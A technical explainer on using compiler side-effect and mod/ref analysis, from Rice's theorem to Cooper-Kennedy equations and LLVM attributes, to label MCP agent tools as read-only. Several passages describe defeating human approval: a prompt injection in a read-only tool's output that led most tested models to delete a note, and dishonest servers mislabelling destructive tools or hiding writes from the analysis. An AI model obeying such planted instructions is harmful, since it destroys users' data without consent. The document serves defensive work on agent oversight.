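# Side-effect and purity analysis for telling read-only agent tools from state-changing ones

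## Read-only tools, side effects and the limit set by Rice's theorem

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Most of those actions are calls to tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, including the code that runs when it does. For example, one tool looks up a customer record and another sends an email. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a separate program, an MCP server, offers tools to the agents that connect to it. Some tools only read data, while others write files, change records or send messages. An agent's operator may want a person to approve calls that do any of these things before they run.

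Side-effect analysis, a branch of compiler research, computes what each procedure in a program may change from the program's text, without running it. A side effect, or simply an effect, is anything a call does besides returning a value. Compiler researchers have worked on such analyses for nearly fifty years, mainly to learn which optimisations are safe, but the same analyses can also help determine whether a tool only reads. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no such analysis can be right about every program, so much of the work is deciding which errors to accept.

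### A tool with a misleading name

Consider a tool that fetches a user's new mail from a database:

```python
def get_messages(user):
    rows = db.query("SELECT id, body FROM inbox WHERE owner = ? AND seen = 0", user)
    db.execute("UPDATE inbox SET seen = 1 WHERE owner = ?", user)
    return rows
```

The second line of the body marks every message in the inbox as seen, even though the tool's name suggests a lookup and the description the model reads would probably suggest one too. If an agent calls the tool while summarizing the morning's mail, the user later finds no unread messages in the inbox, and a second call returns an empty list.

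An operator wants to tell read-only tools from state-changing ones because human approval takes time and attention. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Someone who has to approve several hundred lookups a day will soon approve them without reading, so the obvious solution is to let read-only tools run without approval and require it only for the rest.

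Some software already uses read-only marks to decide whether a tool call needs approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts (the applications that run the model and forward its tool calls) and agent development kits, and found no approval step in 32 of them. Seven ask for approval before ordinary tool calls, and one of these, the code editor VS Code, skips this step for tools that their server marks as read-only. OpenAI's Codex CLI also decides from such marks.

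The same study gives an idea of what wrong labels cost. The researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 end-user applications in their set and asked how often a call would go through without any enforced approval. Under the existing defaults the share was 60.7%. It would fall to 5.4% if every application prompted for each tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. What remains is destructive tools whose own marks declare them harmless, and the figure rises to at least 10.6%, across all 41 hosts, once the destructive tools that the automatic extractor had overlooked come in. The stricter default has a price on the other side. Among tools that the extractor had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would go from 32.5% to 82.6%. A false "read-only" lets a deletion through, in other words, and a missing one costs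 a prompt. (These numbers concern destructive tools, a narrower class than state-changing ones. `get_messages` would probably not count as destructive, since someone could set the messages back to unread.)

### What the protocol means by read-only

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets server developers state directly whether a tool is read-only. A tool's definition may include annotations, which are optional properties that describe its behaviour. One of them is the boolean `readOnlyHint`, which defaults to false. According to the MCP schema, a value of true means "the tool does not modify its environment". The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists changes since the November 2025 revision, has no entry on tool annotations.

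Three other hints have equally cautious defaults. A client should assume that a tool without annotations may be destructive, unsafe to repeat, and in contact with outside parties.

All of these are hints, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what a client could do with a flag that it cannot trust. A blog post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project returns to this question. It says that `readOnlyHint` makes it possible for a client to skip the confirmation dialog, but that nothing prevents an untrusted server from setting the hint to true and deleting files anyway. The post suggests that hints that are not fully reliable can still serve as one input to a policy engine that checks them against other signals. An analysis of the tool's code is one such signal,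 because it is based on the program rather than on its author's description. The analysis requires access to the code, which an operator has for a locally installed server but usually lacks for one that a third party hosts.

The one-line definition is too imprecise for analysis because it doesn't specify what belongs to the "environment". Here, a tool is read-only if no call to it, with any arguments, can change external state, meaning anything outside the process in which the tool runs.

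"With any arguments" is a strong condition. The specification's examples include a tool named `execute_sql`, which runs any query it receives. Even if an agent only ever sends it `SELECT` statements, the tool is state-changing because other queries can write to the database. It is often easier to tell whether a particular call writes, since its arguments are known.

The condition also needs exemptions. The 2026 revision deprecates the protocol's own logging feature and directs servers to write logs to the standard error stream or to an external telemetry system. On a literal reading, a lookup that writes one log line has therefore changed something outside its process. Without an exemption for logging, hardly any deployed tool would count as read-only. The exemption has to be explicit about which logs it covers, because an audit table in the production database is also a log.

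A read-only tool can still lead to harm. In one experiment by Yao and colleagues, a read-only tool, `list_notes`, returned a list of titles followed by a planted instruction to delete another note. Four of the five low-cost models tested carried out the deletion, in 479 of their 960 runs. The read-only label describes what a tool changes. It doesn't cover what the tool's output may lead the model to do next, or the privacy of the data the tool reads.

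Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use a finer scale of pure, read, write and destructive tools. A pure tool computes its result from its arguments alone, a read tool looks at state without changing it, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool does something irrevocable. They separate write from destructive by consequence, so sending an email is destructive because people have read it, even though the only difference in the mailbox is one more message. Program analysis can do little to make that distinction, since the code for adding a draft can look much like the code for sending a letter of dismissal. It is better suited to separating read from write, because that depends on which operations the code can perform.

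### Memory effects and external effects

Those operations differ in where the change happens. A memory effect is a change to a variable or object that existed before the call. An external effect is a change outside the process, such as to a file, a database, a remote service or a person's inbox. A function can have either without the other:

```python
def add_total(order):
    order["total"] = sum(order["prices"])
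    return order["total"]
```

```python
def remove_report(path):
    os.remove(path)
    return True
```

`add_total` adds an entry to a dictionary that its caller passed in. The entry is visible to other code that holds the same dictionary, so this is a memory effect, but nothing outside the process changes. `remove_report` deletes a file and alters no object in the program. An analysis that tracks only assignments to variables and objects would get both functions wrong for the operator's purpose. It would flag `add_total`, which can safely run without approval, and miss `remove_report`, whose only effect takes place inside the operating system.

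The words "existed before the call" exclude changes to objects that the function itself creates. A function that builds a list, sorts it in place and returns the largest element has no side effect, because no other code ever held a reference to the list.

Much of the research literature is about a related question, whether a function is pure. Bao and Rompf (2025) point out in *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems* that the term has no agreed definition. They propose a strict one, under which pure code terminates, gives a deterministic result and has no effects, with reading a file or the network counted as an effect. By this standard nearly every useful read-only tool is impure. A weather lookup changes nothing, but its answer varies from hour to hour. A function that is pure in this strict sense is safe to label read-only, but an impure one may be read-only or state-changing.

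Bao and Rompf then set external effects mostly aside, reasoning that a type system can capture them easily, and concentrate on memory. External effects are the easier part in a language whose types show every input and output operation. In Python or JavaScript, any function may call any library and the types don't record the call, so finding the external effects is most of the work.

Memory effects still matter when looking for external effects, because they can lead to them. Many database libraries represent a table row as an object, so the assignment `user.email = new_address` looks like a memory effect, but the library writes the change to the database at the next commit. A tool may also change what a later call does by storing a setting or a function in a global variable.

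A harder case comes from the specification's guidance on tools that keep state between calls, where a server offers `create_basket` and `add_item` and stores the shopping basket's contents itself. If the server keeps its baskets in a Python dictionary, adding an item is only a memory effect, so `add_item` is read-only by the definition above even though it changes the customer's basket. An operator who cares about such state has to count server memory that outlives the call as external, and record that choice too.

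### How an analysis follows effects through a program

In `get_messages` the write is in plain view. More often it lies several calls down, in a helper function or a library, and the analysis has to be interprocedural, which means that it follows effects through calls from one procedure to another. A small example is enough to introduce the parts:

```python
def get_profile(store, key):
    profile = store.load(key)
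    store.touch(key)
    return profile
```

Whether this tool writes depends on what `touch` does, and that depends on what `store` is. A points-to analysis computes the set of objects that each variable or field may refer to, called its points-to set. Suppose it finds that `store` may be either a `MemoryStore` or a `FileStore`. The call graph, which has an edge from each procedure to every procedure it may call, then needs edges from `get_profile` to the `touch` methods of both classes. The call graph and the points-to sets depend on each other, because a new edge brings in code whose assignments can add objects to the sets. Analyses commonly compute the two together until neither changes.

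After analyzing `FileStore.touch`, the analysis keeps a summary of its effects ("updates the timestamp of a file") and uses that summary at every call site in place of the code. Call chains eventually reach code that the analysis does not read, such as compiled routines in the language's runtime or a database driver. For this code, someone writes a summary by hand, called a library model, which might record that `os.utime` changes a file. If the model is missing or wrong, the label can be wrong however careful the rest of the analysis is.

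### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Even if the library models were complete and correct, no program could take the text of an arbitrary tool and always return the right label. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method decides any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem applies to properties of behaviour, such as "returns zero on every input", but not to properties of the text, such as "contains a loop", which a simple search can settle.

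The case that matters for tools has a short proof of its own, by reduction from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can take any machine M and any input w and always answer correctly whether M, started on w, eventually stops. Now write this tool:

```python
def tool():
    simulate(M, w)
    os.remove("report.txt")
```

M and w are constants in the code, and `simulate` runs M one step at a time using only its own local variables, so it has no side effects. Assume that the file exists and, for contradiction, that some classifier always finishes and labels every tool correctly.

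If M halts on w, `simulate` returns, the next line deletes the file, and the tool is state-changing. If M does not halt on w, `simulate` runs forever, the deletion never runs, and the tool is read-only. One could therefore find out whether M halts on w by mechanically writing out the tool's text and checking the classifier's label, without running the tool. This would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do, so the classifier cannot exist.

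Real computers have finite memory, so halting is decidable for them in principle, by running the program until it stops or repeats a state. This is no help in practice, because a process with even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. A time limit on tool calls likewise makes it decidable in principle whether a tool is read-only, since one could try every argument up to the limit, but there are too many arguments to try.

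Rice's theorem, as distinct from this special case, concerns input-output behaviour, and that raises a point about effects. If the output of a function is only the value that it returns, `remove_report` computes the same thing as a function that returns `True` and does nothing else. A property that separates the two is then not a property of input-output behaviour, and the theorem does not cover it. The remedy is to count effects as part of the output. One can describe a tool as a function of its arguments and the state of the world,

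tool(arguments, world) = (value, world′),

and define it as read-only if world′ = world for all arguments and all states of the world. This works for most tools but goes wrong for one that deletes a file and then loops forever. That tool never delivers a world′ at all, and the file is gone. It is safer to take as the output the external writes themselves, as the tool performs them. This choice also makes a tool state-changing if it creates a temporary file and removes it again, which the comparison of worlds would have passed as read-only.

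When a tool's writes are treated as its output, the problem is very close to Rice's original one, which concerns programs that list sets of numbers. If we number every possible external write, each tool lists the set of writes that its calls can perform over all arguments. A tool is read-only exactly when its set is empty. Rice shows that one procedure can list every program whose set contains a given number, and another can list every program whose set is not empty, but no procedure can list exactly the programs whose set is empty.

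Testing can establish that a tool is state-changing, but outside small finite cases it cannot establish that a tool is read-only, which takes reasoning about the code. Suppose a search runs the tool on every possible argument and every possible response from outside, alternating between runs a few steps at a time. If the tool can write, the search will eventually find a write. Otherwise the search goes on forever, and there is no general way of knowing when to stop.

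### What the theorem permits

Rice notes that there will be "special methods for particular functions". His theorem rules out only a method that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong, so practical analyses drop one of these requirements.

Most analyses accept some wrong answers. An analysis over-approximates when it counts every effect that might occur, including some that cannot. It will then label some read-only tools state-changing. These errors are false alarms, and a precise analysis produces few of them. In exchange, the analysis can be sound, which means it never labels a tool read-only when the tool can change state. Chapman's *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software* quotes the definition from DO-333, a standard for formal methods in aviation software, under which a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true";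 here, the property is being read-only.

For the tool in the proof, an over-approximating analysis would find a deletion after the simulation, allow for the simulation ending, and answer "state-changing". That is a false alarm whenever M runs forever. Nobody writes such tools, but false alarms also arise from quite ordinary code:

```python
def get_settings(name):
    return load_settings(name, reset=False)
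```

Suppose `load_settings` deletes the settings file when `reset` is true. An analysis that keeps one summary of `load_settings` for all its callers records the deletion in that summary and attributes it to the caller `get_settings`, even though no call to `get_settings` can trigger it. A summary that included the condition on `reset` would avoid this error but require more computation.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because an analysis that labels every tool state-changing never misses an effect. MCP's defaults treat tools without annotations this way. Bao and Rompf note that a type system could likewise be sound by declaring all code impure, so they compare type systems by how much of the pure code each can recognise as pure. Tool analyses can be compared by the share of read-only tools each identifies as read-only without missing an effect in any other tool.

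Under-approximation errs in the opposite direction. The analysis counts an effect only on positive evidence, such as a write that occurred in a test run or the name `os.remove` in the tool's own source file. It passes everything else as read-only, so its errors are missed effects, which leave state-changing tools labelled read-only. For an operator this is usually worse than a false alarm, because the tool can then write without a prompt. False alarms also matter, because prompts may stop working as a safeguard if users get them for four out of five harmless tools, as in the stricter default that Yao and colleagues modelled.

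The word "sound" often has opposite meanings for dynamic and static analysis. Smaragdakis (2016) observes in a talk abstract that people typically call a dynamic analysis (one that runs the program) sound if it warns only of true bugs, and a static analysis sound if it catches all of them. The definition above follows the static usage, which is standard for effect analysis.

An analysis can also return "unknown" when it cannot determine whether a tool changes state. An operator who uses the labels to decide which tools need a permission prompt has to treat "unknown" as "state-changing", so for that purpose the label is no better than a false alarm. It does help people who review the tools by hand. Reviewing forty unresolved tools, each listed with a reason (the analysis has no model of a library, or the target of a call is unclear), is much less work than reviewing four hundred tools that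 all carry the same warning.

Finally, one can accept only programs written in a restricted language. In Haskell, a function's type shows whether it can perform input and output. Type-and-effect systems attach a list of possible effects to each type, and capability systems track the values that grant access to effectful operations, such as a handle to the file system. These systems still reject some harmless programs, but the programmer discovers this while writing the code and can rearrange it. Bao and Rompf report that very few of the many effect systems in the literature have users outside experimental settings, and that many people regard the best known of those few, Java's checked exceptions, as a failure.

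Restriction works better for small special-purpose languages. Kovalenko and Redchych let a model combine several tool calls into a small program that can only pass fields of earlier results to later calls. Because the program has no loops or arithmetic, static analysis can decide which calls are redundant. But this restricts only the program the agent writes, not the code of the tools, and many existing tools are already written in general-purpose languages. Yao and colleagues found 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official MCP registry, of which 17,554 were public, original and active repositories in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. None of these languages uses types to separate input and output from computation.

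### Reachability in a call graph

An algorithm can easily decide the related question of whether a call to `os.remove` is reachable from a tool's entry point in a given call graph. It starts at the entry point, follows each edge, marks every procedure it reaches, and stops when no unmarked procedure is left to visit. The search always ends because the graph is finite. Its running time is proportional to the number of procedures and edges, so programs with hundreds of thousands of procedures pose no difficulty. Rice's theorem does not apply because the question is about the graph, not the program's behavior when it runs.

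The difficulty now lies in how well the graph matches the program. In the graph of the tool that simulates M, the deletion is reachable whether or not M halts. The search therefore answers "reachable" in both cases, which is correct for the graph, but the tool is read-only if M never halts. Edges that no execution follows cause more false alarms. If the graph lacks an edge that some execution does follow, the analysis can miss a deletion that happens. No algorithm can build the exact graph for every program, with an edge precisely where some execution makes the call. The proof is the same as the one that ruled out a perfect classifier, with the deletion replaced by a call to another procedure.

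### Soundiness

Missing edges tend to come from language features that choose code while the program runs, such as `eval`, which executes a string as code. In *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2015) wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool without deliberate unsound choices. The typical tool has a sound core that over-approximates the common features of the language, for example by considering both branches of every conditional. It under-approximates a few features that experts know to be troublesome. If it can't work out in advance which string `eval` will receive, it may treat the call as if it did nothing.

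They named such analyses "soundy": sound except for specific, well-identified features. The word separates them from analyses whose designers never aimed at soundness.

The implementers know that they can handle `eval` soundly by assuming it may do anything. But the analysis must then label every tool that can reach an `eval` as possibly deleting every file, so the label is useless to the operator. The analysis also runs more slowly, because its imprecision forces it to carry enormous sets of possibilities from one procedure to the next. In a set of lecture slides, Smaragdakis gives the example of a Java program that loads a class by a name it computes at run time. An analysis could allow for every possible class at that point, but he considers the result too imprecise.

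An effect analysis can miss writes made through any language feature it ignores. The 2015 article describes the consequences for Java and JavaScript. In Java, ignoring reflection (which lets a program inspect and call its own code by name) can hide much of the codebase from the analysis, and native code may have side effects that the analysis misses. In JavaScript, ignoring `eval` and dynamic loading leaves out whole stretches of execution.

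Livshits and colleagues argue that most applications, including code completion, bug detection and security analyses, can tolerate a soundy analysis, which ignores some language features. Read-only labels are a poor fit for that list. A bug detector that misses some bugs is still useful for the ones it reports, but "read-only" is a claim that a tool changes nothing, so a single overlooked deletion makes it false. A soundy analysis can therefore show only that a tool is read-only provided that no ignored feature hides a write.

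The condition matters more if the server's author is dishonest. With an honest author, the analysis misses writes only as often as ordinary code happens to make them through the ignored features, and that rate can be measured. A dishonest author can look up which features the analysis ignores and use them to hide a deletion, so a soundy analysis offers little more assurance than the `readOnlyHint` it was meant to check. Yao and colleagues assume an honest server in their threat model, while MCP's rule about untrusted annotations is meant for dishonest servers.

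Part of the loss can be recovered by having the analysis return "unknown" instead of "read-only" when a tool can reach an ignored feature. The analysis may then miss fewer effects, but more tools have to be checked by hand. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common the feature is, and according to the 2015 article, nearly all JavaScript programs above a certain size call `eval` at least occasionally. The article asks that every published analysis name the features it ignores and test the consequences of ignoring them, for example by comparing its results with what the same programs do when they run. Smaragdakis's slides call this empirical soundness, and the aim is to measure the unsoundness and bring it close to zero. For tools, this would mean running those labelled read-only and counting how many of them write.

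## Mod/ref analysis in compilers

Mod/ref analysis computes, for each procedure or call, the set of variables that it may modify (MOD) and the set that it may read (REF). Compiler researchers worked it out in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for Fortran, because procedure calls were getting in the way of optimisation. Take three lines in which `Y` is a global variable:

```fortran
Y = 2.0
CALL SUB(X)
Z = Y + 1.0
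```

The compiler can set `Z` to 3.0 and skip the addition at run time only if it knows that `SUB` doesn't change `Y`. *Interprocedural Optimization* (Cooper, Kennedy and Torczon, 1986) gives the general rule that, without precise information, a compiler has to assume a call modifies and uses every variable the call can access. According to *Interprocedural Constant Propagation* (Callahan, Cooper and colleagues, 1986), such assumptions were the main reason good Fortran compilers produced considerably worse code around calls to separately compiled procedures.

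The assumption became a bigger problem with parallel computers. *The Program Summary Graph and Flow-sensitive Interprocedural Data Flow Analysis* (Callahan, 1988) describes PTOOL, a program from Rice University that checks whether the iterations of a Fortran loop can safely run at the same time. Two iterations conflict if both access the same memory location and at least one modifies it. When a loop contains `CALL SUB(A,I,X)` and PTOOL has no information about `SUB`, every argument and global variable is a possible conflict. A summary showing that `SUB` modifies only `X` rules out most of these. The Rice group found that summaries shrank the graph of possible conflicts by up to 90% for loops that call external routines.

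Cooper and colleagues note that a variable's presence in MOD means only that the call may change it, so the compiler can rely only on a variable's absence. If `Y` is missing from the set, its value is the same after the call as before. A read-only label means that no external resource appears in the tool's MOD set, which is the kind of fact the analysis can guarantee.

### Separating side effects from aliases

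A procedure's own assignments are easy to collect, and adding its callees' effects is also easy if procedures share only global variables. Reference parameters make this harder because each becomes a second name, or alias, for the caller's variable, and an assignment under either name changes both. *Interprocedural Analysis*, a set of University of Wisconsin lecture notes, gives an example in which the main program calls `a(g)`, where `g` is global, `a` passes its parameter `f1` on to `b`, and `b` sets its parameter `f2` to zero. Going by the names in the code, `b` modifies `f2` and `a` modifies `f1`, but both also modify `g` because all three names refer to the same location.

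Banning showed in 1979 that an analysis does not need to add aliases to the side-effect sets as it propagates those sets up the call graph. His method first computes the side effects as if there were no aliases, only translating parameter names into the caller's names at each call. It separately computes which names may be aliases in each procedure, and finally adds to each set the aliases of its members. Myers independently reached the same results and had nearly finished his paper, *A Precise and Efficient Algorithm for Determining Existential Summary Data Flow Information* (1980), when Banning's came out.

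Both methods are flow-insensitive, so they ignore the order of statements and the conditions on branches inside a procedure. Myers explains that this does not make them less accurate about what a call *may* modify, because any assignment in the body may happen when the procedure runs if every path through the code is counted as possible. Determining whether a call *must* modify a variable is much harder, because the analysis has to check all the paths. Myers classed that problem as co-NP-complete, so it very probably has no fast algorithm. An operator doesn't need to solve it, because a tool that sometimes deletes a file is already state-changing.

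The price of counting every path as possible is false alarms such as the earlier one for `get_settings`.

### The equations

Cooper and Kennedy expressed the computation as a short set of equations. Let p and q be procedures, and let e be a call site, a place in p that calls q.

IMOD(p), for immediate modifications, contains the variables that p's own statements modify, leaving calls aside. RMOD(p) contains the reference parameters of p that a call to p may modify, either in p itself or in a procedure to which p passes them on. The function b_e translates names at the call site. It replaces each parameter of q with the variable that p passes for it, keeps global variables as they are, and drops q's other local variables. The first equation adds to p's own modifications those that its callees make through parameters:

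IMOD+(p) = IMOD(p) ∪ ⋃ b_e(RMOD(q)), over all call sites e in p

The second brings in the callees' effects on global variables:

GMOD(p) = IMOD+(p) ∪ ⋃ (GMOD(q) − LOCAL(q)), over all procedures q that p calls

GMOD(p) is the set of variables that a call to p may modify, ignoring aliases, under the names that p uses. LOCAL(q) contains the variables that q declares, including its parameters. The equation removes them because they have no meaning in p, and IMOD+(p) already accounts for changes made through the parameters.

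The aliases come last. ALIAS(p, x) contains the names that may refer to the same location as x while p runs. For a call site e in p,

DMOD(e) = b_e(GMOD(q))

MOD(e) = DMOD(e) ∪ ⋃ ALIAS(p, x), over all x in DMOD(e)

DMOD(e) is what the call modifies directly, and MOD(e) is the final result for that call. REF has parallel equations that start from IREF(p), the variables that p's own statements read. These equations also account for parameters passed by value, because a call such as `p(x)` reads `x` if p uses the parameter.

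### Two tools worked by hand

Nothing in the equations requires the members of the sets to be variables. They work equally well for files or database tables, provided that someone has recorded which library routines change them. Here is a small server with two tools, `get_report` and `purge`:

```python
cache = {}
trash = []

def get_report(name):
    pages = []
    load(name, pages)
    write_log(name)
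    return pages

def purge(name):
    load(name, trash)
    delete_report(name)

def load(name, out):
    text = read_file(name)
    cache[name] = text
    out.append(text)
    expand(text, out)

def expand(text, dest):
    for name in included_names(text):
        load(name, dest)

def write_log(line):
    append_line("access.log", line)

def delete_report(name):
    os.remove(name)
```

A report may include other reports, so `load` and `expand` call each other. `purge` keeps a copy of what it deletes in the global list `trash`. Besides the variables, there are two external resources, `access_log` and `reports`, where `reports` stands for all the report files. Library models record that `append_line` changes `access_log`, that `os.remove` changes `reports`, and that `read_file` and `included_names` change nothing. Python passes lists by reference, so `out` and `dest` are reference parameters.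 Strings can't change, so the sets below leave out `text`, `name` and `line`.

The IMOD sets follow directly from the code. `get_report` assigns its local variable `pages`, `load` changes `cache` and `out`, `write_log` changes `access_log`, and `delete_report` changes `reports`. `purge` and `expand` modify nothing themselves.

The RMOD computation uses a graph with one node for each reference parameter and an edge wherever a procedure passes one parameter on as another. Here `load` passes `out` as `dest`, and `expand` passes `dest` as `out`, so the edges run both ways. A parameter belongs in RMOD if a path leads from it to one that a procedure modifies directly. Both `out` and `dest` belong in RMOD because `load` appends to `out`.

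IMOD+ translates these parameters back into the callers' names. The call in `get_report` maps `out` to `pages`, which was already in the set. The call in `purge` maps it to `trash`, so `purge` now has a modification that doesn't appear in any of its own statements. `expand` gains `dest` in the same way.

Computing a procedure's GMOD set requires the sets of the procedures it calls. `load` and `expand` can call each other, so neither set can be computed first, and the analysis has to treat them as a group. Apart from their own parameters, the only thing either modifies is `cache`, which belongs to both sets because each can call the other. Taking unions then gives the sets for the two tools.

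| Procedure | IMOD | RMOD | IMOD+ | GMOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `load` | cache, out | out | cache, out | cache, out |
| `expand` | none | dest | dest | cache, dest |
| `write_log` | access_log | none | access_log | access_log |
| `delete_report` | reports | none | reports | reports |
| `get_report` | pages | none | pages | pages, cache, access_log |
| `purge` | none | none | trash | trash, cache, reports |

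When an agent calls `get_report`, the translation drops the local variable `pages` and leaves {cache, access_log}. For `purge`, it leaves {trash, cache, reports}. The REF sets of both tools contain `reports`, because both tools reach the `read_file` call in `load`.

The aliases matter inside `load`. `purge` passes `trash` as `out`, so ALIAS(load, out) contains `trash`. For the call from `load` to `expand`, DMOD is {cache, out}, and adding the alias gives a MOD of {cache, out, trash}. Banning's method propagates summaries up the call graph before it adds aliases, so `trash` does not reach `get_report`, which passes its own new list. If the analysis added `trash` to the summary of `load` first, it would wrongly report that `get_report` modifies `trash`.

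So the analysis finds that `get_report`, which anyone would describe as a lookup, modifies two things, the cache and `access_log`. The cache is a dictionary inside the process, so changing it is a memory effect, while the log is external. If the operator exempts `access_log`, `get_report` is read-only by the definition used here, but `purge` is still state-changing because it modifies `reports`. The equations don't determine which effects to exempt, though some later systems for Java let a programmer declare exemptions.

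The result for `purge` depends on the model of `os.remove`. If that model were missing and the analysis treated the call as harmless, the result would be {trash, cache}, with no external effect.

Treating `reports` as a single resource is a simplification. The basic method for Fortran simplifies arrays in a similar way, treating each array as one variable and a store into one element as a change to the whole array. Researchers later extended the method to sections of arrays. An analysis of agent tools could similarly divide a database into tables or a disk into directories.

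### Why the computation takes linear time

Recursion was the main obstacle to computing mod/ref sets quickly. If a program has no recursion, an analysis can visit callees before callers and finish each set on the first visit. In a recursive program, the obvious method is to re-evaluate the equations until no set changes. In *Retrospective* (2003), Cooper and Kennedy recall how the bound on the running time came down. Barth's 1978 method could take time proportional to N³ + V³ for N procedures and V variables, and most compiler developers were reluctant to use a cubic algorithm. Banning gave no bound, and when Cooper and Kennedy examined his formulation, they found that it lacked the properties that make the standard iterative method fast. Their 1984 algorithm came close to linear time by handling global variables and reference parameters separately and by assuming a fixed limit on the number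 of parameters per procedure.

The 1988 algorithm is simpler. It treats both halves as reachability problems, like the search for `os.remove` in the previous section. For global variables it searches the call graph, and for parameters it searches a graph that links each procedure's parameters to the parameters they are passed to in the procedures it calls.

This method is fast because of how it handles recursive groups. In a group such as `load` and `expand`, every procedure can reach every other through calls, so if one may modify a global variable, all of them may, and the group needs only one set. An algorithm by Robert Tarjan finds all such groups in one pass over the graph. Collapsing each group into a single node removes all cycles, so the analysis can process callees before callers and perform one union per call. It handles the parameter graph the same way, with a single yes-or-no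 value for each parameter instead of a set.

"Linear" refers to the number of set operations, which is on the order of N + E for E call sites. Each operation handles a set of up to V members, so the full bound is O((N + E)V). A computer can store a set as a row of bits, one for each variable, and combine 64 of them in one instruction, so a union over 10,000 variables takes 157 such instructions. Cooper and Kennedy regard the bound as the best possible because the answer is itself that large, with a set of up to V members for every procedure and call. In 1989 they showed how to compute the aliases within the same bound. For tools, the factor V may hardly matter, because an operator who tracks forty external resources can fit each set into one 64-bit word, though the memory effects that lead to external ones would need more room.

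Callahan's measurements suggest speed was not a serious problem even with the older iterative method. The largest program he measured, MCNPC, had about 41,000 lines of Fortran and 941 calls. Solving for MOD took 48 milliseconds for parameters and 1.25 seconds for global variables on an IBM mainframe, not counting the time to build the graphs.

Once a compiler uses facts about other procedures, a change anywhere in a program can invalidate code it has already compiled. Cooper and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the new sets with the old. If a call's MOD set has gained a variable, the compiler may have to recompile the procedure that contains the call. If the set has only lost variables, the old code remains correct, though perhaps slower than necessary. Read-only labels can become outdated in the same way. A library update that adds an external write to `load` invalidates the label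 on `get_report`, while an update that only removes writes leaves existing read-only labels correct. An operator could store the MOD set with each label and recompute the set whenever a dependency changes.

### Pointers in C

These methods suited the Fortran of their day, which had no pointers. In C, the statement `*p = 0` stores zero in whatever location `p` points to, so a procedure's IMOD set can no longer be read directly from its text. An analysis with no information about pointers has to assume that the store may change any heap object and any variable whose address the program takes. Banning's separation also no longer works. Aliases between reference parameters arise at a call and stay the same until the procedure returns, but a pointer assignment can create an alias partway through a procedure, and a callee can leave its caller with new aliases.

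The solution was to compute the aliases first and the side effects afterwards. Landi, Ryder and Zhang (1995), in *Interprocedural modification side effect analysis with pointer aliasing*, describe the first complete design and implementation of such an analysis for C. Their preliminary results, presented at a conference in 1993, showed that an indirect store corresponds on average to a store into 1.2 locations. The 1995 report gives 1.1. The smallest possible figure is 1, so little ambiguity was left. However, one location in the analysis often stands for many heap objects, because a running program may create any number of them and the analysis has only a finite number of names. Much of the work on later analyses for Java went into telling heap objects apart.

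Slides for a University of Illinois compiler course, *Interprocedural Analysis* (2022), describe the method. For each assignment, the analysis uses the aliases that may hold just before the assignment runs to find the variables it may modify. The union of these sets over a procedure's assignments serves as IMOD. The analysis then adds the effects of calls, translating names at each call site, and repeats until the sets stop growing. It does this separately for each calling context, represented by the aliases that hold when the procedure starts, and merges the contexts only in the final result.

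Context matters when tools share a helper. Suppose `get_report` and `purge` both wrote through `write(handle, data)`, the first with a handle to the log and the second with a handle to the report files. An analysis that merges all callers finds that `handle` may refer to either, so it attributes both writes to both tools. `get_report` then appears to change the reports, and exempting log writes cannot remove this false alarm. An analysis that keeps the two contexts separate avoids it by attributing to each tool only its own write.

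In *A Schema for Interprocedural Modification Side-Effect Analysis with Pointer Aliasing* (1998; journal version 2001), Landi, Ryder and colleagues tested two versions of their analysis on 45 C programs of 250 to 30,000 lines. One used an alias analysis that took account of statement order and calling context, and the other used one that ignored both. The first version was about 20% more precise on average but at least ten times slower. The second still did much better than the worst-case assumption and was good enough for some uses. A compiler runs many times a day, but an operator needs to analyse a tool only once per release, so the slower version looks like the better choice for labelling tools if it can handle the size of the code. It may not, because even a small tool server can easily bring in libraries far larger than any program in this test.

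Function pointers add a further difficulty. The equations require a known call graph, but a call in C may go through a function pointer, so the graph depends on the pointer analysis, as it did for `get_profile`. Fortran programs could pass procedures only as parameters, which kept the problem manageable, though the exact method still required a lot of computation. According to the Illinois slides, the amount grows as N^(k+1), where k is the largest number of procedures that any procedure receives as parameters. In Python and JavaScript, the difficulty extends to most calls because functions are ordinary values.

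### Function attributes in LLVM and GCC

Few commercial compilers analysed whole programs systematically. Cooper and Kennedy name those of Convex, Cray and Digital, and add that most such compilers used some variant of the Cooper-Kennedy algorithm. A much coarser form of the idea is now standard in GCC and LLVM, the compilers used for most C and C++ software. Both attach attributes to functions that summarise what a call may do to memory.

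GCC gives programmers two such marks, the attributes `pure` and `const`. A `pure` function may read memory but must have no effect that the rest of the program can observe, other than returning a value. An example is `strlen`, which counts the characters in a string. The attribute `const` is stricter, because the result also must not depend on memory that may change between calls. A function that squares a number can be marked `const`. GCC's `pure` is therefore weaker than the strict sense of purity that Bao and Rompf proposed.

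Since version 16, LLVM has used a single attribute, `memory`, to specify whether a function may read or write memory and which broad classes of memory it may access. `memory(none)` means the function does neither, `memory(read)` means it only reads, and `memory(argmem: read)` means it reads only through pointers in its arguments. A separate class covers memory that the code under compilation can't access directly, such as a memory allocator's private records. These few classes replace the thousands of variables in the equations. GCC's mod/ref pass, available since version 11, is finer-grained and also records which kinds of object a function reads and writes and through which parameters.

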